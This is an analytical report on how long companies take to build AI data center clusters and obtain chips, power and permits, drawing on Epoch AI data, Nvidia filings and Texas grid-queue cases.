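# How long private companies take to build AI computing clusters and train frontier models

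## What a lead time measures and how the dates are known

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, on clusters. A cluster is a set of accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs) networked so that they can work on one training job. To build one, a company has to secure chips, electricity and buildings, then install and test the equipment. A lead time is the time between a stated start, such as a chip order or the clearing of land, and a stated end, such as delivery or the day the first chips run.

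Many quoted lead times omit the start point, the end point or both. In September 2024, Elon Musk posted that his company xAI had built the Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days "from start to finish" (reprinted in Fortune, 2024). Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, took about 29 months, going by the dates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centers. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that xAI builds about seven times as fast.

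The 122 days and the 29 months measure different things. Musk's 122 days end with 100,000 chips running inside an old Electrolux factory. The 29 months begin on open land and end with the eighth building of a campus that has about ten times the computing power. Abilene's first building, which is closer in size to Colossus 1, took 16 months. That is still about a year longer than Colossus 1 took, partly because xAI did not have to build the factory. Musk never said what counted as the start. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first site work, a new road, to 24 April 2024, which is 131 days before Musk's post. So the 122 days look about right for work on the site, but a planner can't learn from them how long xAI spent finding the building or ordering the chips.

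### What a cluster consists of and who supplies it

The basic unit of an AI data center is the rack. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack, the NVL72, as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centers. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips because fans cannot remove that much heat. The coolant passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the hall release it into the air. The site also needs a substation for grid power, often its own gas turbines, and usually diesel generators for backup. All of this equipment must work before the chips can be used.

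In Epoch AI's data, "AI data center" is a little broader than "cluster". Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, are within about 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network connects them. The distinction hardly matters at Abilene, because the builder designed the campus to put hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network. At other sites, the total may overstate what a single training run could use.

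Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, designs, builds and operates the halls at the Abilene campus, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and by Primary Digital Infrastructure pay for them, according to the joint-venture announcement from Crusoe (2024). Oracle leases the site for 15 years and fills it with Nvidia chips that it buys itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion in Nvidia AI*. OpenAI runs its models on those chips.

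Each of these companies reports its own milestone. In 2024 Crusoe promised that its tenant could begin to move in during the first half of 2025. Crusoe (2025) later wrote that the first two buildings had power within a year of the start of construction in June 2024, and that Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025. That was roughly on time by Crusoe's measure. OpenAI, the last company in the chain, did not have a fully working first building until late September.

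Companies' roles at a site can also change. Epoch AI's *Records* defines a site's owner as whoever owns the AI hardware. It lists users separately and names one for only 71 of 96 sites. xAI (Epoch AI now lists the owner as SpaceXAI) built Colossus 1 for its own models, but Anthropic has used all of it since about June 2026. Oracle now lets some customers bring their own hardware, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on the earnings call covered in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

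### Where the clock starts and stops

The start date that matters most to a planner is the date the company decided to build, which companies rarely publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the usual industry range of 18 to 30 months "from concept to commissioning" (the final testing), which includes months of planning that a count from land clearing leaves out. Order dates are nearly as hard to find. The press reported Oracle's $40 billion chip order for Abilene in May 2025, a month before the first racks arrived, but the date of the report doesn't show when the contract was signed.

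Announcements are easy to date, but they don't reliably show when work began. Crusoe announced the Abilene project in July 2024, according to CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development*, weeks after work had started on site. OpenAI announced Stargate, the programme to which the campus now belongs, in January 2025, according to the data center directory Baxtel, when construction had been under way for half a year. Sources also disagree about when construction began. Epoch AI dates land clearing to 31 May 2024, Crusoe gives June, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) gives July. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts from vertical construction, when the buildings begin to rise, and gets 12 months for the first two buildings.

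The table shows lead times for the same campus measured from four of these starting points. The campus's first building began operating in late September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two followed around 1 November 2026.

| Start of the clock | Date | Months to first building in operation | Months to last building in operation | Source of start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | 31 May 2024 | 16 | 29 | Epoch AI |
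| Crusoe announces the project | July 2024 | 14 | 27–28 | CommercialSearch |
| Vertical construction | September 2024 | 12 | 25–26 | Cleanview |
| OpenAI announces Stargate | January 2025 | 8 | 21–22 | Baxtel |

The same campus can therefore count as an 8-month project or a 29-month one. Land clearing has a large advantage over the other starting points because outsiders can see it.

The end date needs to be chosen as carefully as the start date. A finished structure is the weakest choice. Crusoe had topped out the eighth building (put the highest part of its frame in place) by November 2025, about a year before Epoch AI expects its chips to be running. First operation, the date on which the first building's chips have power and are usable, is the most useful end date for anyone who wants to start computing. A popular milestone for whole campuses, reaching 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, comes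 much later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, though many of those dates were still forecasts.

The start of training is a fourth possible end. It can come early, because a company can train a frontier model before the whole campus is finished. NVIDIA says that training on Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived, but not how many of the 100,000 chips were used. Magouyrk said in September 2026, when six of the eight buildings at Abilene had been handed over to the customer, that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there.

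A campus built in phases also has more than one start date. Crusoe (2025) says work on the last six Abilene buildings began in March 2025. The last of them took about 20 months from that date, so for the first nine or ten of the 29 months, Crusoe had not yet started on most of the campus.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

A data center's capacity in megawatts can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses and is typically about 1.3 times as large. For individual sites, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a ratio of 1.2 at peak for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence. At those ratios, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has between 0.71 and 0.83 GW for its computers. If a company announces "a gigawatt" without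 saying which kind, the IT power could therefore be 1 GW or as little as 0.71 GW.

Computing power needs its own unit because chips differ so much. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a site could perform each second and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak rate of one Nvidia H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024. The quotient is the site's size in H100-equivalents. For Abilene's first two buildings the numbers run as follows:

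- IT power is 206 MW, and facility power at a ratio of 1.4 is 288 MW.
- About 100,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs have a combined peak of 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
- Dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 255,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 for each B200.

The amount of computing per megawatt varies between sites. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in September 2024, and Abilene's first buildings have about 1,240. In Epoch AI's data, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest site by power but ranks third by computing. All of these are peak figures, and a training run achieves only part of the peak.

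Chip counts are easy to misread because Nvidia's product names are similar. A "GB200" module holds two B200 GPUs, while a "GB200 NVL72" rack holds 72. Crusoe wrote in May 2025 that each Abilene building would operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", but it evidently meant 50,000 GPUs. At 100 kilowatts each, 50,000 racks would need 5 GW, and each building has 103 MW of IT power.

### How Epoch AI dates a site

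Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements. To find the start date, it looks for freshly cleared land, mostly in free, coarse images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. These are available about every three days if skies are clear. Epoch AI also buys sharper images, but these are much rarer; the Abilene record lists five. Analysts use them to count chillers and generators and to see whether the substation has cables. In September 2025, they judged Building 1 finished partly because cars were parked in neat rows beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2.

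Permits fill some of the gaps. Backup generators and gas turbines require air-quality permits, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings. Texas filings also give expected completion dates, which can make an estimate look more exact than it is. For example, Epoch AI dates Building 2 at Abilene to 24 December 2025 because a state filing gave that day as the expected completion date, but the images show only that the building was unfinished on 26 September and looked finished on 15 January.

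Chips inside a finished building can't be seen from outside, so the date of first operation usually involves an assumption. By default, Epoch AI adds 150 days to the date the roof is completed, to allow for fit-out (the installation of power, cooling, racks and network). If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before it counts the building as operational. For some buildings that do not exist yet, it adds six months to the completion date in the permit. The 150 days can be too short. Building 4 at Abilene had its roof by 26 September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it started operating on 23 May 2026, at least 239 days later.

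Power estimates come mainly from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a hall leaves it as heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of several hundred cooling products to fit a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Multiplying that capacity by the number of units, and correcting for heat that does not come from computers, gives IT power. At a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, this method gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure derived from the permit.

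The same unit can run harder or more gently, so the model can in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI first reported errors of no more than a factor of 1.5 where it had another figure for comparison. In its current documentation, it reports results between 77% and 118% of the reference value and estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Part of the improvement comes from tuning the model on the same reference cases, so errors at new sites could well be larger. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

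An error in estimating a campus's power does not change the date of land clearing, and it has only a small effect on later dates. Epoch AI's six estimates for Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. At 190 MW, the campus passed 1 GW with its sixth building, in September 2026, and at 139 MW it needed the eighth, around 1 November. The difference is about seven weeks in a lead time of 29 months.

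The gaps in the data are probably the bigger problem for a planner. Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites it tracks hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%), mostly in large American data centers. It adds a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely. The data omit projects that were abandoned while waiting for a permit or a grid connection, as well as the months that successful projects spent waiting before the land was cleared.

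### What company statements can and cannot show

Company statements can correct dates estimated from satellite images, because companies know what is inside the halls. Epoch AI had counted Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene as working from 1 April 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI then moved the date for those two buildings to late May and the date for the last two from July to November. In June, Oracle said it had delivered 42% of the capacity, according to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*. Epoch AI's revised dates would have four of the eight buildings, or 50%, working by then, so the late May date may still have been slightly early.

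Documents for investors tend to be the most specific, but they can still need interpretation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses a SpaceX securities filing that lists about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts (MW) of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus 1. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as the power drawn by the servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power.

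Press releases and social media posts are less precise. Some companies call a site "operational" once it draws power, others only when the cluster is online. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the "steel structures" of its hall in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days before the announcement, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The promised dates also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an "initial project phase" in December 2026.

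Differences in definition cannot explain every gap. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had launched as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster, a claim repeated in Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI's estimate for that week is 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW of facility power at its usual ratio of facility to IT power. Even if the cooling model were off by a factor of two, the site would still have been well short of a gigawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, it passed a gigawatt between April and June.

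## Securing chips by order or by rental

A company that orders accelerators already in production can expect them in about half a year. If production has to start from scratch, delivery is more likely to take nine months, and in a shortage other customers' orders can delay it further. A company that rents a finished cluster can start within weeks, but clusters of frontier size rarely become available.

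### From wafer to rack

Most leading accelerators begin at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC builds up the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer, so each wafer spends months in the factory. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, put the average time at about 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

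An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer to make than its processor. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in 2024 that these companies need more than six months to turn a blank wafer into a finished stack. They can do this while TSMC makes the processors, so the longer of the two production times determines the wait.

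Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that packaging and testing an ordinary chip takes about six weeks, and a large processor with several memory stacks is harder to package and test. Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the accelerators into racks and test them.

| Step | Approximate duration | Basis |
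|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 14–20 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
| HBM, made in parallel | 26 weeks or more | TrendForce, 2024 |
| Advanced packaging and testing | 6 weeks or more | Semiconductor Industry Association, for ordinary chips |
| Rack assembly and testing | 2–4 weeks | Rough assumption, with all parts at hand |

The longest sequence of steps includes making the memory and takes 26 + 6 + 3 = 35 weeks, or about eight months, with no waiting between steps. In July 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar figure of nine months for making new H20 chips (a model for the Chinese market) from scratch. The table's figures are a few years old. Processing times change slowly, but newer memory has taller stacks, so the memory step has more likely lengthened than shortened.

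Buyers have often waited less than that. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an order of tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year. It based this partly on Meta, which needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to a cluster. Nvidia can deliver an order in less time than it takes to make a chip because it starts production before it has the order. In January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory and had secured supply "beyond the next several quarters", according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

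Nvidia can also record a sale before the chips reach the company that will use them, because its direct customers include server makers. In the quarter to July 2026, companies headquartered in Taiwan accounted for 28% of its revenue, up from 19% a year earlier. Much of that money probably came from firms that still had to assemble the racks. It therefore helps a buyer to ask when complete, tested racks will arrive at the site.

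### Memory is probably the scarcest part

Nvidia also has to wait for parts, and its commitments to suppliers show where it expects shortages. It had $50.3 billion of supply commitments in October 2025. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* puts the figure a year later at $390 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue roughly doubled over the same year.

| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
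|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

Nvidia's supply commitments rose most between April and July 2026. In its filing for that quarter, Nvidia (2026) described them as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities". The Korean wire report by 정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*, attributes the July total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. These contracts suggest that memory is the most likely bottleneck in late 2026, but the evidence is indirect because a company might also sign long contracts to fix a price. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

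Nvidia's filing also breaks the $279 billion down by fiscal year. (Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027.)

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

Nvidia's July supply commitments of $92 billion exceeded its estimated needs for the second half of fiscal 2027. Revenue for those six months should be about $246 billion, made up of $115.8 billion already reported and the $130 billion that Nvidia forecasts for the current quarter. Product costs are about a quarter of revenue, so Nvidia needed roughly $62 billion of supply. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, forecasts revenue growth of 75% for fiscal 2028. That implies sales of about $740 billion and product costs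 of about $185 billion, of which the July commitments covered a little under half.

These numbers are rough because some of the commitments pay for factory capacity, some cover products for later years, and Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some before it places firm orders. Still, they suggest that Nvidia had secured its parts for the rest of 2026 by the summer. Whether a buyer can get Nvidia chips in that period depends mostly on how Nvidia divides up its output. A smaller chip company without such contracts may struggle to get the memory at all.

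### Why a backlog is not a lead time

A supplier's backlog consists of the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered. Dividing the backlog by the supplier's sales rate does not necessarily give the waiting time.

In November 2025 Nvidia had "visibility" into $500 billion of sales over 14 months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). "Visibility" is looser than a backlog, since it can include orders that Nvidia merely expects. The latest quarterly data-center revenue is $107.6 billion, about 93% of the $115.8 billion total that Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026. The division gives:

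- $500 billion ÷ $107.6 billion = 4.6 quarters, or about 14 months.

At the time of the forecast, though, quarterly data-center revenue was only $51.2 billion:

- $500 billion ÷ $51.2 billion = 9.8 quarters, or about 29 months.

The second calculation was the only one possible in 2025, and it was wrong by a factor of two because it assumed sales would not grow. Nvidia will have sold about $455 billion of data-center products between late October 2025 and January 2027, based on its quarterly sales so far and its forecast for the current quarter, which is close to the promised pace. Part of the $500 billion may also have shipped before November 2025, because Kress counted it from the start of that year. Most of those chips have now shipped, so the 14 months in the first calculation are a poor guide to an order placed today.

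Some larger backlog figures are not Nvidia's. The $2.5 trillion backlog in the headline of EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) is what customers have ordered from the cloud industry, which will deliver much of it as computing services over many years. Dividing it by Nvidia's quarterly sales would therefore give a misleading wait of almost six years. Nvidia's supply commitments measure what it owes its suppliers, so they are not a backlog either.

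Even a correct backlog gives only an average. Suppose a supplier makes 100,000 accelerators a month and has orders for 1.4 million. A new customer's wait depends on what else is true:

| Assumption | Wait before the new order's turn |
|---|---|
| Constant output, strict order of arrival | 14 months |
| Output doubles over a year | about 10½ months |
| Constant output, but 600,000 of the ordered chips are for later years | 8 months |
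| Constant output, and a favoured customer's later order for 300,000 goes first | 17 months |

The third case is common because customers often order chips for halls they have not finished. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". A customer in that position may be glad to take delivery later, so that someone with power and space can take its place in the queue.

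### How a buyer gets a better place

Suppliers of scarce chips can choose which customers to serve first. Three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, and cloud companies usually get new products early. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin racks in the quarter to October 2026, and they were soon running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Kress expects the major AI labs to contribute only about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2026. Most of the rest comes from companies that may rent chips to the labs, so how soon a lab gets chips often depends on when its cloud provider gets them.

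Customers can also trade delivery slots. In June 2024, CNBC published internal Nvidia emails from December 2023 about 12,000 H100s that Tesla was due to receive. Musk had Nvidia send the chips to his social media company X instead, and Tesla got X's later delivery slots in exchange. X got its chips months earlier and Tesla months later, while Nvidia's total backlog stayed the same.

Paying in advance helps if the money reserves a particular month's output. In the example above, a customer who has bought 50,000 units of the fourth month's production waits four months, whatever the backlog. If the money is only a deposit on a place in the general queue, others may still go first. The contract should therefore name quantities and delivery dates, and state what the supplier owes if it misses them.

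A supplier may even offer financial incentives to win a customer. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI at a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. In exchange, the campus will use Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a nominal price as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips. A buyer as large as OpenAI has much more bargaining power than a first-time customer who wants 10,000 accelerators.

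### Contracts for other accelerators

Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom offer alternatives to Nvidia. Broadcom designs custom chips with its customers and helps Google develop the TPU. The table compares four large agreements by announcement date, because the companies rarely publish signing dates. The delivery dates for the last three are what the companies promised when they announced the deals.

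| Accelerator and customer | Announced | First delivery | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 for Anthropic | December 2024 | In use by October 2025 | about 11 |
| AMD MI450 for OpenAI | 6 October 2025 | Promised for second half of 2026 | 9–15 |
| Broadcom custom chip for OpenAI | 13 October 2025 | Promised for second half of 2026 | 9–15 |
| Google TPU for Anthropic | 23 October 2025 | Promised for 2026 | 2–14 |

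First deliveries therefore come around a year after the announcement, which is no faster than buying from Nvidia. This is expected, because the companies depend on the same factories and the same three memory makers.

The first delivery is also a small part of each agreement. OpenAI's contract with AMD covers 6 GW of chips, with 1 GW in the first round, and its programme with Broadcom covers 10 GW and runs to the end of 2029. Anthropic's agreement with Google is for up to one million TPUs. For a planner who needs a whole cluster by a certain date, the relevant delivery date is that of the last rack.

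A custom chip takes much longer to obtain if design time is included. OpenAI and Broadcom had worked together for about 18 months when they announced their programme, and the first chips were due 27 to 33 months after that work began. A company building a single cluster is therefore unlikely to save time by designing its own accelerator. Using an existing TPU or Trainium chip avoids the design period, but the buyer may have to adapt its training software, and Trainium is normally available only through Amazon's own cloud.

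### How long it takes to add supply

When existing production is sold out, making more chips requires more factory capacity. The quickest way to add it is to put new machines into an existing factory. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this takes about two years. The equipment, much of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The factory then has to install it and raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

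Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years. American chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, plus time for permits and other preparation. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. A factory that had to wait for a federal environmental review would take much longer, because those reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expects the reviews to matter less under the current government.

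Memory factories take about as long. Micron held a groundbreaking ceremony for a new factory in Idaho in September 2022, and in late 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. SK hynix was faster with M15X, an extension of its site in Cheongju, South Korea. It approved the project in April 2024 and opened the first clean room in October 2025, but it still had to install most of the equipment before production could start.

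These durations mean that decisions from 2024 and 2025 largely determine how many accelerators the industry can make in 2027. An upgrade approved in December 2026 would increase output from about the end of 2028, and a new factory approved then would do so from 2030 or 2031. Nvidia's supply commitments follow a similar schedule, staying near $90 billion a year until January 2029, two and a half years after the July filing, and then falling to almost nothing.

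Nvidia could double its data-center revenue in a year, even though adding capacity takes two, partly because its suppliers had begun expanding earlier. Nvidia can also take over capacity that had served other products. Moving capacity from one customer to another quickly helps the customer that receives it, but does not increase the world's supply. Nvidia also sells more expensive systems than before, so its revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips.

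### Renting instead of buying

Small clusters are easy to rent. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 Google's cloud took reservations six hours to three days ahead and offered up to 1,024 TPUs at once, while Amazon initially offered 512 GPUs for up to two weeks. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a training run achieves) perform somewhat more than 10²⁴ operations, the same order of magnitude as the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024. A frontier training run in 2026 needs far more, and no cloud provider keeps a cluster of that size free to rent at short notice. In Nvidia's quarterly results in November 2025, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

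A large cluster usually becomes available at short notice only if its owner no longer needs all of it. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic contracted for all of Colossus 1, with access due within the month. By then SpaceX owned the cluster, having acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX could presumably spare Colossus 1 because it had the larger Colossus 2 for its own models.

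It took Anthropic roughly a month to get a cluster that draws about 300 MW. Abilene's first building took 16 months, and even xAI's conversion of the Memphis factory took about four. Renting was faster only because xAI had already built the cluster. The deal also added no computing power to the world's total, so other companies cannot all do the same.

Renting does not save time when the landlord has yet to build the site. In August 2026, Nvidia signed guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio, but it expects the first of nine construction phases to finish in its fiscal 2029, which begins in February 2028. OpenAI will therefore wait at least 18 months for the first part of the site. For Grok 3, the model it trained on Colossus 1, xAI first tried to work with Oracle's cloud, then bought its own hardware because it expected that to be faster.

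| Route | Typical time to first use | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rent up to about 1,000 chips | hours to days | The provider has free capacity |
| Rent a finished large cluster | about a month | The owner can spare it |
| Buy chips for a finished hall | about 6–9 months | The supplier allocates production |
| Rent a cluster not yet built | 18 months or more in the Ohio case | The landlord completes it on time |

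The main risk of renting is losing the cluster before its replacement is ready. A tenant can gauge this risk by comparing the notice period with the time it would need to find other computing power. If the landlord can end the contract at three months' notice and new chips take six months to arrive, a tenant that orders them the day it receives notice could still spend three months without a cluster. If it also had to build a hall, the gap could exceed a year. The risk is greater when the landlord competes with the tenant, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, because the landlord may want the chips back for its own models.

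Some contracts let the provider stop serving a customer and sell the capacity to others at higher rates. Nvidia has promised to buy $36 billion of services on these terms from smaller AI cloud companies, which use its hardware. Nvidia accepts this because it wants outside customers to use the chips, and its own obligation shrinks when they do. A lab in the middle of a training run could not accept such a clause, because it could lose its chips before the run finished.

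A cloud company that rents chips to a lab may also run out of money. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of cloud companies' data center leases, and those companies have put $712 million in escrow to cover part of Nvidia's possible losses. The guarantees protect the owners of the buildings, but a lab that rents from a failing cloud company could still lose access to its chips.

A rented cluster may also have older chips. Colossus 1 started in 2024 with H100s, which do less computing per megawatt than newer chips. That is probably acceptable to a lab that needs computing power next month, but a lab that has secured the electricity and can wait a year would get about 70% more computing from the same power with chips like those in Abilene's first buildings.

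## Permits and connection to the grid

Getting permits and power for a large data center can take longer than building it. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that going from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years. If a project took four years in total and construction took 16 months, as it did for Abilene's first building, the earlier steps would take about 32 months.

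### The steps and how long they take

A developer first needs control of the land, through a purchase, a lease or an option to buy. The local government then has to allow a data center there, which often means rezoning. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025 and promised the first 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026. The county approved the project in April 2026, 14 months after the announcement and five months after the company broke ground. In June, work on the shell of the first building had still not started, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

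The main environmental permit usually covers air pollution from generators. In November 2025, New Mexico received applications for the gas plants of an Oracle campus in the state. It planned to decide in April 2026, but after about 7,155 public comments it ordered a hearing and postponed the decision to July.

Meanwhile, the utility or grid operator carries out a load study. Engineers add the new customer to a model of the network, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and list the upgrades needed to prevent this. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, currently expects its studies to take two years. It wants to cut that to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

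The connection agreement turns the study's results into a contract that sets how much power the customer may draw, from what date, and who pays for the upgrades. The developer should check whether that date is for the first megawatts or the full amount, because the two can be years apart.

Finally, the utility and the developer build the substation and any new lines. The energy news outlet Latitude Media, reporting on research by the firm Sightline Climate, writes that a large data center typically takes more than a year to energize once it has its permits. That time includes work on the halls as well as the substation.

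| Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval | 14 months from announcement | Cloudburst in Texas, 2025–26 |
| Air permit | 5 months planned, 8 after extension | New Mexico gas plants, 2025–26 |
| Load study | 2 years, or 1 under the proposed rules | PJM Inside Lines, November 2026 |
| From permits to power | more than 1 year | Sightline Climate, early 2026 |

The first two rows are single cases, and other counties and states may be much faster or slower. Adding up the rows would overstate the total time, because a developer can apply for zoning, an air permit and a load study at the same time. In PJM's area, the load study is probably one of the steps that determine the total time.

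### Why queues fill with speculative requests

Customers that want a large grid connection join a queue to have their requests studied. A customer's place matters because engineers usually assume that those ahead of it will connect. Suppose a line has 500 MW to spare and a speculative project has already asked for 400 MW. A serious project that then asks for 300 MW will seem to need a new line. If the speculative project drops out, the engineers have to redo the study, and the serious project may have lost a year over a line it didn't need.

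Developers have reason to request more power than they need. They can't tell which site will get its permits and power first, so they often pursue several in parallel, as Latitude Media reports. A company that needs one 500 MW site and applies in four places adds 2 GW to the queues. Other requests come from landowners and new developers who have neither financing nor a customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the total in American large-load queues at more than a terawatt in June 2026, about twice their December 2025 figure.

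By April 2026, ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, was assessing more than 410 GW of connection requests, over 87% of them from data centers. Texas's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" demand. Even the remaining 99 GW would more than double the record peak if all of it were built and ran at the same time.

Speculative requests can also distort utilities' forecasts. PJM planned to procure 6,800 MW of generating capacity as a backstop for data center demand. Utilities then lowered their large-load forecasts, and analysts at the bank Jefferies said that the procurement could shrink to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If the target covers the gap between demand and supply, a modest cut in the demand forecast can close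 most of that gap, so a 91% smaller procurement wouldn't mean that 91% of the forecast demand was imaginary.

### How Texas filters requests

Texas Senate Bill 6 makes it harder to hold a place in the queue for a grid connection without a real project. A large customer must document that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for the connection study, and agree to terms that let the grid operator curtail its power.

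The $100,000 fee alone is unlikely to deter a developer planning a gigawatt campus. Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment at Abilene at $32 billion, and the fee is about 0.0003% of that. The site control requirement probably screens out more applications, because a developer that applies in four places has to pay for land or options in all four.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings began to slow once the law applied. But the queue has kept growing, from 438 GW in June (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) to an estimated 474 GW in early August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The law may have slowed this growth, but the queue is still far larger than the grid could supply.

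In June 2026, Texas also approved a new process for studying requests to connect large loads to the grid, starting with a first group called Batch Zero. The utility CenterPoint expected about 14 GW of projects in its area to qualify for that group (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

On 3 August, before ERCOT had completed that review, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections pending an audit of the queue. Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, and the state may deny grid access to those that don't (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). By mid-September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish by December.

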